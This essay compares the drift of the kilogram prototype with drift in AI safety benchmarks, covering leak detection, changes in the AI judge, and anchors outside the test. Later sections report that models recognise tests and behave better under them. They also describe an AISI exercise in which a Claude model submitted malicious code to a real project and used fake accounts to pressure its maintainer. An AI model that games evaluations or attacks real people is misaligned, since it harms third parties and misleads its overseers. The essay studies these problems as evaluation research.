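The keeper has to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed before calling any change a shift. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday. A model that always refuses 700 of 1,000 requests, never refuses 100, and refuses the other 200 half the time has an average score of 80%. The standard error is 0.7 points for one run and 0.3 points for the average of five runs. These errors are much smaller than the error in comparing two different sets of items, because the items stay the same.

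Inconsistent answers can therefore be common while the total score barely changes. Suppose a model gets 97% of 500 questions right on a single run, but only 86% right on every run when the keeper repeats the test many times. If the runs are independent, the other 14% of questions would give a single run's score a standard error of at most about 0.7 points.

*The Moving Target* estimated that chance alone would move scores by 2.22 points on average between generations of a chat model, for tests of 200 items with three versions of the prompt. The observed average was 8.00 points, and nearly half of the changes were decreases. These were small open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Most of the 8 points reflects real differences between models, so that average is a poor guide to the normal range. A keeper who tolerated changes that large would miss a leak of a fifth of the benchmark,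 which would raise scores by 4 points.

The wording of problems affects a model's score more than chance does. *The Wording Effect* tested eight models on mathematics and general knowledge, with each problem written in about 20 ways. On average, the share of problems a model got right in every wording was 74.7 percentage points below the share it got right in at least one. That figure compares two extremes, so it is far too large to use as the error in an ordinary score.

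The results of applying the same kind of rewording to every problem are more relevant. Adding blank space made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, and splitting a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Rewriting problems in the style of a program made 41.2% of correct answers wrong but corrected 21.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that had scored 80% would score about 51%. Changing the prompt format between two test dates therefore in effect changes the measuring instrument.

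The models largely agreed on which rewordings hurt performance most, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, so giving a check model the same rewordings should remove much of the effect. A few rewordings are enough for most purposes. Testing five revealed 74% of the problems whose answers ever changed between right and wrong, and testing ten revealed 93%. Whether this holds for refusals is unknown.

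### From an alarm to a diagnosis

The procedure below adapts the washing and re-weighing of the kilogram to a benchmark. It follows D, the gap corrected with check models.

1. Run the new model and the check models several times on both sets, with identical prompts. A shift that disappears was chance.
2. Repeat this with five to ten rewordings, the same ones for both sets and all models. If the shift disappears, it depended on the exact wording. That could be an accident, or it could mean that the model has memorised the text.
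3. Look for leaked and faulty items, and leave them out of every model's results.
4. Recalculate D from the stored answers. Then leave out a second batch of more doubtful items and recalculate again. If the second batch changes nothing, this kind of cleaning has probably done what it can, as with the third wash.
5. Add the result to a chart of earlier ones.

In the third step, the keeper must choose the items to delete on outside evidence, such as a search of training data, without looking at which ones the new model got right. Otherwise the deletions could erase the difference between the models, whatever its cause. Suppose the new model refuses 840 of 1,000 public requests and a check model refuses 800, with 100 that only the new model refuses and 60 that only the check model refuses. Deleting 40 of the 100 that only the new model refuses would bring both models to 800 out of 960.

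For the last step, a control chart plots each result against the average of early results, with warning lines usually three standard deviations away. Kubarych and Abbott describe how the American standards institute uses such charts for K4 and its other check standards, to decide when to send a prototype back to the BIPM. (The charts gave no warning after 1999, when the prototypes grew heavier together.)

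A control chart is good at catching one large jump. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is better for small shifts that persist, because it adds up the excesses. With D in standard deviations, a common version is

S = max(0, previous S + D − 0.5)

with an alarm when S passes 4. The 0.5 stops ordinary scatter from accumulating. If the scatter follows a bell curve, this test catches a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 8 models on average, compared with about 44 for a single upper warning line at three standard deviations. Without any shift, it gives a false alarm about once in 340 models.

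In the following invented series, D has a standard deviation of 1 point, and two benchmarks start with identical results. The sixth model sets off the alarm for both, although no single result comes near 3 points. The keeper of benchmark A then finds 90 leaked requests among 1,000, while the keeper of benchmark B finds 10. Each removes the leaked requests and recalculates everything.

| Model | D before removal | S before removal | A: D after | A: S after | B: D after | B: S after |
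|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.3 | **4.4** | 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.1 | 0 | 1.7 | **4.9** |
| 8 | – | – | −0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | **6.4** |

Benchmark A recovers. The 90 requests explain its shift, because models that would have refused 80% of them gain about 1.8 points by refusing them all. Benchmark B sets off the alarm again with the next model, so its shift remains after the cleaning, perhaps because developers have tuned their models to the public score or because the search missed translated and reworded copies.

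Even benchmark A may not be back where it started. Washing a cylinder removes the dirt, but deleting a leaked request from a benchmark doesn't remove what the model learned from it. If that learning carries over equally to the other 910 requests and the sealed ones, D returns to zero while both scores stay too high. To remove the effect, the developer would have to take the leaked requests out of the training data and retrain the model.

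## Finding out which part of the measurement moved

When a shift remains after every attempt to clean it away, the keeper still has to find its source. The object that seems to have changed may have changed very little. Something like this happened with the American prototypes.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which looks after K20 and K4, sent K20 to the BIPM in 2010 for its first calibration in about ten years, and sent K4 in early 2011. The BIPM did not wash either cylinder. K20 came back 45 µg heavier than in 1999, and K4 came back 53 µg heavier. Kubarych and Abbott of NIST call changes this large over so short a time unprecedented for either cylinder.

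When NIST checked K20 against K4 and a newer prototype, K79, neither difference had changed by more than 4 µg. K4 was 77 µg lighter than K20 in 1999 and 69 µg lighter in the new calibrations, so the difference changed by only 8 µg while both values rose by about 50 µg. K79 then came back 47 µg heavier than in 1996, and K92, which NIST had bought in 2008, gained 22 µg in three years.

Kubarych and Abbott treated the gains as changes in the cylinders. Nobody knew when the gains had happened, so NIST could not correct its earlier calibrations. The institute warned customers that weights calibrated after December 2010 could appear to jump by 45 µg and advised laboratories doing the most precise work to have their reference weights recalibrated.

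### How much of the gain came from the reference

The BIPM had calibrated all four prototypes against its working standards, which it had last compared with the IPK in 1992. When it next used the IPK in the 2014 campaign, it found that every working standard had lost between 18 and 88 µg. Stock reports that the as-maintained unit was off by 35 µg. Anything weighed against the worn standards, including the American prototypes, had therefore looked too heavy.

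According to Germany's standards institute, the PTB, national prototypes need a correction of about −4 µg for calibrations in 2003, changing roughly linearly to −35 µg for 2013. Linear interpolation gives −26 µg for 2010. The table, in micrograms, applies this estimate to all four prototypes and treats the error before 2003 as negligible, as the BIPM does.

| Prototype | Earlier value | Later value | Apparent gain | Estimated share from the reference | Remaining gain |
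|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20 | −39 (1999) | +6 (2010) | 45 | 26 | 19 |
| K4 | −116 (1999) | −63 (2011) | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| K79 | +358 (1996) | +405 (2012) | 47 | 32 | 15 |
| K92 | +335 (2008) | +357 (2011) | 22 | 9 | 13 |

By this estimate, K20 was at −20 µg in 2010. It was at −19 µg when it arrived in 1999, before it was washed, so its change after the wash may have been little more than the usual dirt building up again. The new certificate probably also made NIST's own scale slightly less accurate, because by this estimate it replaced a value that was 19 µg too low with one that was 26 µg too high.

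The straight line may not hold for 2010. The BIPM record of the 2015 meeting describes a wear model that fitted best if the wear began in 2004, when staff modified one of the balances. In that model, the drift nearly stopped in 2010, when the balance went out of service. Almost all of the 35 µg error would then have been present when K20 was weighed, so K20's real gain would be only about 10 µg. K4's next calibration fits this version a little better. Its value fell by 1 µg between 2011 and 2013. For the straight line to hold, K4 must have lost 7 µg while the growing error in the reference offset 6 µg of the loss. Either way, the reference accounts for more than half of K20's apparent gain.

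K20 should have a corrected certificate, because CIPM (2015) recorded that the BIPM would update the certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013. Neither the BIPM nor NIST appears to have published it. NIST now traces its mass scale through a 2019 calibration of K20.

### Why the BIPM missed it

Between 1992 and 2014 the BIPM had about ten working standards. Comparing them gave only the differences between their masses, so staff had to assume that some had stayed constant. They chose the assumption that made the set look most stable and adjusted the recorded values of the others.

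Suppose three standards lose 20, 30 and 80 µg. Staff see only that the second has lost 10 µg relative to the first, and the third 60 µg. They judge the first to be stable and lower the recorded values of the other two by 10 and 60 µg. The three standards now agree, but each recorded value is 20 µg too high. In the real set, even the least worn standard had lost 18 µg by 2014, so always choosing the least worn one as the reference would not have prevented the error.

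According to Stock, the BIPM had noticed the relative drift within the set but not the common drift, because the IPK was not available. Staff may not have needed the IPK itself. The official copies had stayed within a few micrograms of it since the early 1990s, so weighing one of them in 2008 would probably have exposed an error of about 20 µg. But the copies were in the safe too, and staff did not yet know how stable they were.

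The BIPM put the uncertainty of its unit at 7 µg, a fifth of the actual error. At the 2015 meeting, a NIST delegate called this mismatch the biggest issue and asked the committee to recognise Lars Nielsen of the Danish institute DFM, who had first identified a possible problem with the scale. Davis agreed and said it was a shame that Nielsen's work was only then being published. That work is probably the analysis in Nielsen, Davis and Barat (2015), *Improving traceability to the international prototype of the kilogram*.

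In *Redefined but Not Perfected*, Abbott later attributed the abnormal wear to a malfunctioning balance. The BIPM tested a different balance in 2014 and found no wear.

Laboratories around the world agreed well during this period. In *Key comparison of 1 kg stainless steel mass standards* (Becerra, Borys and colleagues, 2014), 16 national laboratories weighed steel cylinders that the BIPM had sent round between October 2011 and early 2012. Fourteen agreed within their uncertainties, which the report cited as evidence of "good uniformity" in mass measurement worldwide. But all the laboratories had got their kilogram from the BIPM. Their agreement showed that they could pass on a value consistently, but they would have agreed about as well if that value had been wrong.

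The one hint was that the laboratories' results averaged 9.8 µg below the BIPM's, with a standard uncertainty of 3.6 µg. Many of the laboratories presumably relied on calibrations from years when the error was smaller, which would produce a difference in this direction. Dirt on their prototypes would do the same. Becerra and colleagues recommended studying how standards age and calibrating national prototypes more often.

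### Five parts of an AI test that can move

NIST could not go back and redo a 1999 weighing with the 2010 reference, but the people who maintain a benchmark can save a model's answers and have the current judge grade them again.

At least five parts of the measurement can move, and each needs its own control:

- **Public items.** The control for leaks is D, the corrected gap between public and sealed scores.
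- **The scorer.** To find out whether an AI judge or its instructions have changed, the keeper re-scores stored answers.
- **Test software and settings.** These include the prompt format, the limit on answer length and the amount of randomness. The keeper re-runs a check model and compares its new answers with its stored ones, using the same judge for both.
- **The served model.** A company can alter a model, or a filter in front of it, without changing its name. The keeper runs it again once the other controls have come out steady.
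- **The sealed copy.** The keeper compares it with a set that has been used less.

The next table shows what each change should do if it happens alone. These predictions are inferred from how the parts of the measurement fit together, and nobody appears to have tested the whole scheme.

| What changed | Stored answers, re-scored | Check model, re-run | Public score of the model under test | Public minus sealed | Sealed minus less-used set |
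|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Moves | Moves | Moves | Little change | Little change |
| Software or settings | Steady | Moves | Moves | Little change | Little change |
| Served model | Steady | Steady | Moves | Little change | Little change |
| Public items leaked | Steady | Steady | Rises | Rises | Steady |
| Sealed items leaked | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls | Rises |

If several things have changed at once, the keeper should first work out whether the judge has changed, because every other measurement depends on its scores. If both the public and the sealed items have leaked, the gap between their scores may not change, but comparing them with the less-used set would still show the leak.

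Stored answers have two weaknesses as a control. First, they come from older models, so they won't reveal that a judge has become stricter only about some newer style of answer. The keeper can address this by adding a batch of recent answers each year. Second, they can show that two versions of a judge disagree, but people have to label some of the answers to determine which version is right.

### Monitoring the judge with human labels

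In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) builds a monitoring system around such labels. Li considers a company that runs a language-model product and has an AI judge score its output continuously. If the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

The company first sets aside a few hundred answers that people have already scored. Li calls this an anchor set, although it tracks only the judge and doesn't detect leaked items or changed software. After every few ordinary items, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen answer from the set. The answers and the human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

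A separate monitor watches the product for falling scores. The verdict depends on which alarm goes off first:

1. If neither goes off, nothing has changed.
2. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the judge has changed. Li calls this grace period the guard window.
3. If the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the guard window, the product has changed.

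The anchor test works like a series of bets against the judge's stability. An account starts at 1, and each re-scored answer multiplies it by

e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and q₀ is the average of g at the start. The stake λ can depend only on earlier results. This account grows if the judge becomes harsher, and a second account with the sign reversed grows if the judge becomes more lenient.

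While the judge stays the same, e averages 1 and the account doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the account ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often anyone looks. With five qualities to score and two directions, there are ten accounts, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. If the judge starts marking every answer 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, g falls by 0.05. With λ = 1, the account then grows by 5% with each re-scored answer and passes 100 after 95 of them.

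An ordinary significance test does badly here because it has a 5% chance of a false alarm every time someone runs it. Li ran one after every new observation and got false alarms in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li tried the system on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries), with a Gemini model as the judge. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 labelled answers after every fifth item, and the guard window was 300 items. The cells show in how many of 60 runs the system attributed a change to the judge, to the product and to neither.

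| What really changed | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 / 0 / 58 | 2 / 0 / 58 |
| Product got worse | 2 / 41 / 17 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| A newer model became the judge | 60 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 10 |
| The judge got stricter instructions | 57 / 3 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |
| Stricter instructions and a worse product | 53 / 7 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |

The third row is weak evidence because the newer judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07, and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. As Li points out, the monitor could hardly have raised a false alarm about the product. The stricter instructions are a stronger test because they lowered most scores and could set off both alarms.

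Success also depends on re-scoring the labelled answers often enough. With 50 labelled answers and one re-scored after every 20 items, the system missed the newer judge in 56 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, using those 50 answers and a guard window of 50 items, the system wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other, because evidence accumulated faster in the product monitor.

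Li also compared the betting test with the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. With its threshold set to give about 10% false alarms, Page–Hinkley detected the slightly lenient judge in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs, while the betting test detected it in 97%. On TL;DR, the detection rates were 40% for Page–Hinkley and 83% for the betting test. A keeper who uses CUSUM for D may therefore want a more sensitive test for the judge.

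The last row of the table shows a deliberate limitation. When both alarms go off close together, the verdict is always "judge", so a real decline in the product can go unreported until someone has dealt with the judge. Li also notes that the test pools all topics, so it is weak at detecting a judge that has changed on only one, and that the human scores may go out of date if people's standards change.

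Another problem is that Li treats the starting average q₀ as exact because the judge's first scores are stored. If the judge can give the same answer different scores, q₀ contains some chance error, and that error could look like drift in a long enough run. Scoring the labelled answers several times at the start would reduce this error.

For a benchmark that runs once a year, the keeper can use the simpler method of re-scoring all the stored answers each time. Human labels are not strictly necessary for detecting a change. In Li's formula they cancel out on average, because the same human score enters both g and q₀. Comparing each answer's new mark directly with its old one should usually give a more sensitive test. But the risk of a false alarm still grows with each test, and ten yearly tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one.

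### Tracing a six-point fall

Suppose a company's model scored 78.0% on the 1,000 harmful requests last year and scores 72.0% this year, under the same name. The keeper has stored last year's answers and has a check model that refuses 700 of the requests. The keeper takes these readings:

| Answers | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Company's model, last year | Last year's | 78.0% |
| Company's model, last year | Today's | 74.0% |
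| Check model, last year | Last year's | 69.5% |
| Check model, last year | Today's | 66.0% |
| Check model, fresh run | Today's | 66.1% |
| Company's model, this year | Today's | 72.0% |

The first two rows contain identical answers, so the changed judge accounts for 4 of the 6 points. The check model's fresh run scores almost the same as its stored answers under today's judge, so the software and settings probably haven't changed. That leaves the company's model to account for the other 2 points.

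The keeper should measure the judge's effect on each model's own answers. Subtracting the check model's fall under the new judge, which is only 3.5 points, would have been a mistake because the effect depends on how often a model refuses. People labelled 300 of the stored answers, 240 as refusals and 60 as compliant. Last year's judge recognised 228 of the refusals and today's recognises 216, while both mistake 6 of the compliant answers for refusals. Because the new judge misses more refusals, it lowers the score most for a model that refuses often.

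Chance is an unlikely explanation for the remaining 2 points if 40 requests went from "refused" to "not refused" under today's judge and 20 went the other way, because the standard error of the difference is then about 0.8 points. To make sure, the keeper can run the model a few more times and check the sealed copy. A similar fall there would mean the model now refuses this kind of request less often in general.

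We can also use the labels to estimate the real change. Today's judge marks 90% of refusals and 10% of compliant answers as refusals, so a one-point change in the model's true refusal rate moves the score by only 0.8 points. A 2.0-point fall in the score therefore means the true refusal rate fell by about 2.5 points, from 800 requests to 775.

The keeper still can't tell whether the company retrained the model, changed its hidden instructions or loosened a filter in front of it. The check model runs on the keeper's own machine, outside the company's systems, so the keeper would need the company's records to find out.

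## Shifts that every copy shares, and the lack of a physical anchor

The keeper can detect a new judge by re-scoring stored answers, and can usually detect a leak by comparing scores on the public and sealed sets. But some changes raise a model's score on every set written from the same recipe without making the model safer in ordinary use, and neither check detects them.

More copies would not reveal a shared error, because it cancels out of every comparison between them, as it did with the kilogram cylinders. The keeper needs an anchor outside the copies, which the kilogram lacked for most of the 130 years that a cylinder defined it.

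### From a cylinder to a constant

On 20 May 2019 metrologists stopped defining the kilogram by the IPK and instead fixed the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is one kilogram metre squared per second, and the metre and the second already had their own definitions, so fixing the constant fixes the kilogram. A laboratory with the right apparatus can now find an object's mass without comparing it with another mass, which metrologists call realising the unit.

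A Kibble balance does this by weighing an object against an electromagnetic force. A coil of wire hangs in a magnetic field, and operators adjust the current *I* until the force on the coil supports the object's weight. Then *BLI* = *mg*, where *B* is the strength of the field, *L* the length of the wire and *g* the local pull of gravity. *B* and *L* are hard to measure accurately, so the operators also move the coil through the field at a known speed *v* and record the voltage it generates, *U* = *BLv*. Combining the two equations removes *BL* and gives *m* = *UI*/(*gv*). Quantum electrical standards tie voltage and resistance to the Planck constant and the charge of the electron. The charge cancels out in the product *UI*, leaving the mass in terms of the Planck constant, lengths and times.

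The other method counts atoms. Technicians polish a crystal of nearly pure silicon-28 into an almost perfect sphere about 94 millimetres across and measure its volume *V* with lasers. They use X-rays to measure the width *a* of the eight-atom cube that repeats throughout the crystal. The sphere therefore contains 8*V*/*a*³ atoms, roughly 2 × 10²⁵, and physicists can calculate the mass of one atom from the Planck constant. To find the sphere's mass, they multiply the two numbers, correct for defects in the crystal, and add the mass of the thin layers on its surface.

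Neither method can show whether the IPK lost mass in its first century. Before 2019, laboratories had measured the Planck constant with masses traceable to the IPK, and metrologists chose the constant's fixed value so that the IPK would still weigh one kilogram on the day of the change. The new definition therefore carried over the IPK's mass at that time, without correcting for any mass the IPK had already lost. The change did give the IPK's mass an uncertainty, which Stock and Davidson report as 10 µg.

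If a benchmark's keeper adds an outside check five years after freezing the file, they can partly avoid this limit by running the new check on a check model stored on the freezing date.

### How far the realisations disagree

In 2017 metrologists had eight measurements of the Planck constant, some of which differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. If each country had switched to its own apparatus, their kilograms would have disagreed by more than the measurement uncertainties could explain. The Consultative Committee for Mass (CCM) therefore asked laboratories to use an agreed consensus value. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*, this arrangement will last until the independent realisations agree well enough.

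The CCM updates the value after each international comparison. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. Ten institutes each measured one or two of their own weights using a Kibble balance, a similar device or a silicon sphere, and sent them to the BIPM. Staff there compared the weights with one another and with a reference calibrated against the BIPM's platinum-iridium working standards, which still carry the mass of the IPK. The table shows how far, in micrograms, five institutes' results differed from the BIPM's platinum-based values in the three comparisons so far.

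| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, Canada (Kibble balance) | −3.4 | +3.8 | +9.5 |
| NIST (Kibble balance) | −18.5 | −15.8 | −15.0 |
| BIPM (Kibble balance) | +6.4 | −39.1 | −17.8 |
| NMIJ, Japan (silicon sphere) | −16.6 | −8.6 | −21.5 |
| PTB (silicon sphere) | −39.9 | −46.3 | −18.5 |
| Weighted mean of the comparison | −18.8 | −15.2 | −10.7 |
| Consensus value adopted afterwards | −2 | −7 | −12 |

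In the latest comparison, the ten results ran from +9.5 µg for Canada to −51.1 µg for Switzerland. This spread is unremarkable given the stated uncertainties of 12 µg to 54 µg. But China's two weights disagreed by 195 µg. Nobody found a clear reason, and the organisers left one of them out.

In 2021 the Canadian and German results were 50 µg apart, almost three times their combined uncertainty. PTB later found that its software had overestimated the background in X-ray spectra of the spheres' surfaces and so underestimated the oxygen on the silicon. The correction added about 14 µg to the estimated mass of the surface layers. A similar error had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021. The Canadian and German results are now 28 µg apart.

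The consensus value for 2026 started from the plain average of the three weighted means, −14.9 µg, which was 7.9 µg below the previous value. The CCM's rules allow a review to limit each step to 5 µg, to prevent large jumps in the world's mass scale as experiments improve and the participating laboratories change. The review applied this limit, and since 1 March 2026 laboratories have treated the IPK's mass as 1 kg − 12 µg, with an uncertainty of 20 µg. The average had a calculated uncertainty of only 4.7 µg, but the CCM chose 20 µg as typical of a mature experiment.

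The consensus value averages several sets of data, so it also moves when an old set drops out. Its fall from −2 to −7 to −12 µg therefore does not show that the IPK is losing mass. The comparisons moved the other way, from −18.8 to −10.7 µg.

Metal cylinders are still necessary under this system, because the consensus value is an offset from the BIPM's as-maintained unit. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty of that unit's stability since 2019 at 5 µg. Comparing the cylinders can reveal a change of a few micrograms within five years, but only relative to one another. Comparison with the constant, which cannot drift, takes a long time to reveal a small change. If the IPK and all its copies lost 0.5 µg a year, two readings with independent uncertainties of 20 µg would have to differ by about 55 µg to rule out chance, which would take 110 years. With the uncertainty of about 7 µg that a single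 comparison achieves, it would still take about 40 years. A sudden error as large as the 35 µg one in the working standards would be detectable much sooner.

### Training on look-alikes

Developers who know what a safety benchmark is about can write thousands of similar situations without seeing any of its items. A model trained on those situations will tend to do better on both the public and the sealed items, because the developers imitated the method that produced both sets.

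In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on older Claude models. Their test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of similarly structured dilemmas, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and then ran the test on it. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

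| Training data | Size | Bad behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Look-alikes, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Look-alikes, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Look-alikes, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The largest look-alike dataset and the advice dataset did equally well on this test. Kutasov and colleagues report that in a separate automated audit, training on look-alikes failed to reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. They saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on look-alikes, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The researchers call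 training on look-alikes risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Test leakage does not explain the result, because the initial training of the experimental models ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. Scores on a sealed set of dilemmas written the same way would presumably have improved along with scores on the public set, so D, the corrected gap between them, would have stayed near zero.

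A keeper who sees both scores rise therefore cannot tell a narrow improvement from a broad one, since the advice training also raised the score and its improvement did carry over. Knowing how a developer trained the model may not settle the question either. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if their developers used different documents at an earlier stage of training.

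### When a model recognises the test

A model can still recognise secret items as test items by their style, because they are written in the same style as public ones.

Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests when it takes them to be real and all of them when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of cases, it scores 73%. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test in 40% of cases, the successor scores 82% on both the public and sealed sets, even though it still refuses 70% of the requests it takes to be real.

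The keeper could count how often a model writes that it is in a test, but this misses some cases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools to examine the internal activity of an earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview, and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model suspected a test but had not written about it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, lists test recognition as an important limitation of its own work on sabotage.

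In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

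In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether better training or test recognition explains the drop in attacks. Running the newer models on more scenarios of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict fewer attacks.

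In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model's reasoning in simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

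Good behaviour should count for less when a model suspects it is being tested, since it might act differently elsewhere. But this suspicion may not always raise the score. A model that expects to be graded may refuse more requests, while one that believes the people in a hacking exercise are fictional may attack more freely.

### When the meaning of harm changes

The items in a frozen benchmark reflect what their writers considered harmful at the time, but opinions change. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 requests ask how to check illegal drugs for dangerous impurities. The writers thought a model should refuse, but a few years later most doctors and officials want people to have this information. If a developer then trains its model to answer all 40, the model's score falls by up to four points. If the keeper divided the items at random, the sealed set contains about as many of these requests, so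 the model's score on that set falls too.

New kinds of harm cause the opposite error. Suppose 30% of today's harmful requests are of a kind nobody had thought of when the benchmark was written, such as running a fraud with a cloned voice. A model refuses 90% of the old kinds of request and 50% of the new. It scores 90% on any set of the original items, but it refuses only 78% of today's harmful requests.

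Whether the benchmark has drifted by 12 points depends on what its makers said it measured. If they meant "requests that people considered harmful in 2023", the 90% score is correct, though perhaps less interesting than before. If they meant "requests that people consider harmful", the score is now too high. The keeper has to decide which of these the benchmark tests, and write it down, before freezing the file.

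### Possible anchors

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI tests are not external to the systems they measure, because developers build their systems with the tests in view. They recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same low reading every time, but measurements on the road were far higher.

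They go too far in suggesting that AI models adapt to an evaluation while it is going on, at least for a model with fixed weights. Such a model cannot learn lastingly from a test until someone trains a new version. But the comparison with Volkswagen is a good one, and a safety benchmark needs a check outside test conditions, like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's cars. The table assesses five candidates for this check. The assessments are inferred from what each method involves, not taken from an established ranking.

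| Anchor | What it fixes | Main noise | Its own drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | How a defined group of people answer or label the items | Small panels | People's knowledge and opinions change |
| Time people need | The length of a task in hours of skilled work | Workers differ in speed | Better tools shorten the task |
| Expert audit | The brief: find bad behaviour by any means | Auditors differ | Auditors improve |
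| Controlled trial | The difference a model makes to the people who use it | Few participants | People without the model get other tools |
| Incident rate | Harm in ordinary use | Serious incidents are rare | Reporting and usage change |

**Human performance** is the cheapest of these to measure. A fresh panel can label the benchmark's requests every few years. If the first panel considered 98% of them harmful and a similar panel three years later considers 91% harmful, the keeper has direct evidence that opinion has changed. The labels can't show whether models have trained on look-alike requests or recognize the test, because no model takes part.

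**Task time** is more useful for tests of ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measure a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. They also report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. One obstacle is the cost of timing people on long tasks. Timing ten people on a ten-minute task takes less than two hours of work, but timing them on a 40-hour task takes 400. Task time can also drift, even though the second is a very stable unit, because a programmer with an AI assistant gets more done in an hour than one without.

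For a refusal benchmark, the nearest equivalent to a physical anchor would be the time a skilled attacker needs to get a harmful answer out of a model. That time would shorten as attackers shared their tricks, even if the model stayed the same.

Expert audits come closest to measuring what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Their main weakness is that the auditors change. If they find more problems this year than last, the models may be worse or the auditors better. The keeper can avoid this ambiguity by giving the same auditors an old model and a new one with equal benchmark scores, unnamed and in random order. Suppose both score 80%. The auditors give each model 500 new requests, written without reference to the benchmark, and the old model complies with 20% of them while the new one complies with 32%. The 12-point difference is more than four standard errors. Changes in the auditors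 since last year cannot explain it, because they affect the results for both models.

No published study appears to have run such an audit for a refusal benchmark. The audit would detect training on look-alike requests if the auditors' requests differed enough from the benchmark's. It would detect that the new model recognises the benchmark as a test only if the model did not also recognise the audit as one.

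Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and had their output graded by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the models met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

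A gap that wide is a good reason not to rely on the index alone when choosing a model for such work, but it is weaker evidence of drift. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often leave out tasks that are hard to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark. Only training to the benchmark would be drift, because the omissions could have been there from the start. To tell which explains the gap, Epoch would need to know whether models with equal index scores used to do equally well on its tasks. Tasks from a single organisation may also suit one model better than another.

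Controlled trials measure what a model enables people to do. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, then count how many complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. If 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the researchers need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Random assignment protects a single trial from most outside changes, but trials in different years are harder to compare. If volunteers without the model had an ordinary search engine in the first trial and one with AI summaries in the next, the same model would appear to make less difference.

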